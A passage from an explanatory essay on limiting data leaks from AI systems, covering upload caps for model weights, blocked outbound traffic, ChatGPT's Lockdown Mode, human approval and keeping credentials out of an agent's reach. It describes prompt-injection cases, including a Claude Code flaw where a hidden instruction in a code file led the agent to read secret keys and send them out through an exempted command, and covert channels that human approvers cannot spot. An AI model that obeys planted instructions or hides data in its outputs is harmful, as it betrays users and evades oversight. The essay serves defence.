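Whether that is true depends on how heavily people use the model. Suppose a company's servers send customers 10 billion words a day, or about 60 gigabytes. An attacker who controlled all of that traffic could remove a terabyte in 17 days, but customers would notice they were getting no answers. Using only 1% of the traffic, the attacker would need more than four and a half years. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* therefore suggests that a cap on total uploads might protect the weights even if an attacker had taken over the servers. It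 adds that even if a strict cap proved impractical, the need to control a large share of the traffic would seriously hinder an attacker.

These limits cap the number of bits that can leak. For weights, that also limits the harm, because a small fragment of a model is of little use. The limits don't protect the diagnosis or the key, because a server that can send 60 gigabytes of answers a day can easily leak 256 bits.

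By August 2026, Anthropic had further tightened its systems by blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. Blocking by default removes many channels, but each exception the company allows reopens one, and the rule does not limit how much data that channel can carry.

### Switching off outside communication

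In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter, optional setting for ChatGPT that disables many of the ways an attacker could extract data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, reported that the company began offering it to personal accounts in June and thought it looked "really good".

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of visiting the live sites. Browsing then sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Browsing therefore can't leak data through a web address, the method EchoLeak used, even if no model recognises the attack.

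OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the features users lose when they turn it on. ChatGPT may no longer show images in its ordinary replies, and it can't download files for analysis. The deep research and agent modes stop working. A user who wants ChatGPT to book a trip or fill in forms on live websites therefore has to turn the protection off, which they can do for a single chat.

For company accounts, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. It treats reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, and recommends against any action that writes where an attacker might see it. This advice is close to Lampson's question about which outsiders can observe what a program does. For example, changing a shared calendar might leak information to a stranger, while making the same change to a private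 calendar does not.

Lockdown Mode removes some channels but does not measure the ones that remain. OpenAI says data could still leak through permitted apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. It does not stop prompt injection either, so a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

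### Approval and short-lived credentials

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions limits harm but not how many bits the agent can leak covertly. A person can recognise that a payment is too large or that an email is going to a stranger, but can't spot bits hidden in the choice of a meeting time. Approval therefore works best for a few serious actions whose consequences are visible. Anthropic uses a strict form of it for model weights, requiring two people to authorise access.

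Approval also fails if the software doesn't ask for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally asked users before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites. Its developers had exempted a common command for testing network connections, so a hidden instruction in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through that command without asking the user. The paper adds that administrators can weaken the protection by setting permissions too loosely.

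Owners can also limit the harm from leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys, by replacing them. A key that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who needs two hours to extract it. If the thief extracts it sooner, it still works only until the hour is up. Giving the key fewer permissions limits what the thief can do in that time.

It is even safer to keep the key where the agent can't read it. Anthropic now asks this of outside organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside. Other software can add a key to each permitted request after it leaves the agent's environment, so the agent has no key to leak, however many bits it can send.

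A hijacked agent that can't see the key could still misuse it by making requests that the outside software accepts. If the key allows payments, the agent might pay the wrong person. Keeping the key outside the agent prevents its theft, but how much damage the agent can do depends on the key's permissions.

None of this helps with a fact that its owner can't replace. A patient can't change a diagnosis after it leaks, and it may stay damaging for life. The overseer can withhold the diagnosis from any agent that doesn't need it. For an agent that does, the overseer can either restrict outgoing messages to fixed forms that don't depend on the diagnosis or accept that the agent may reveal it.
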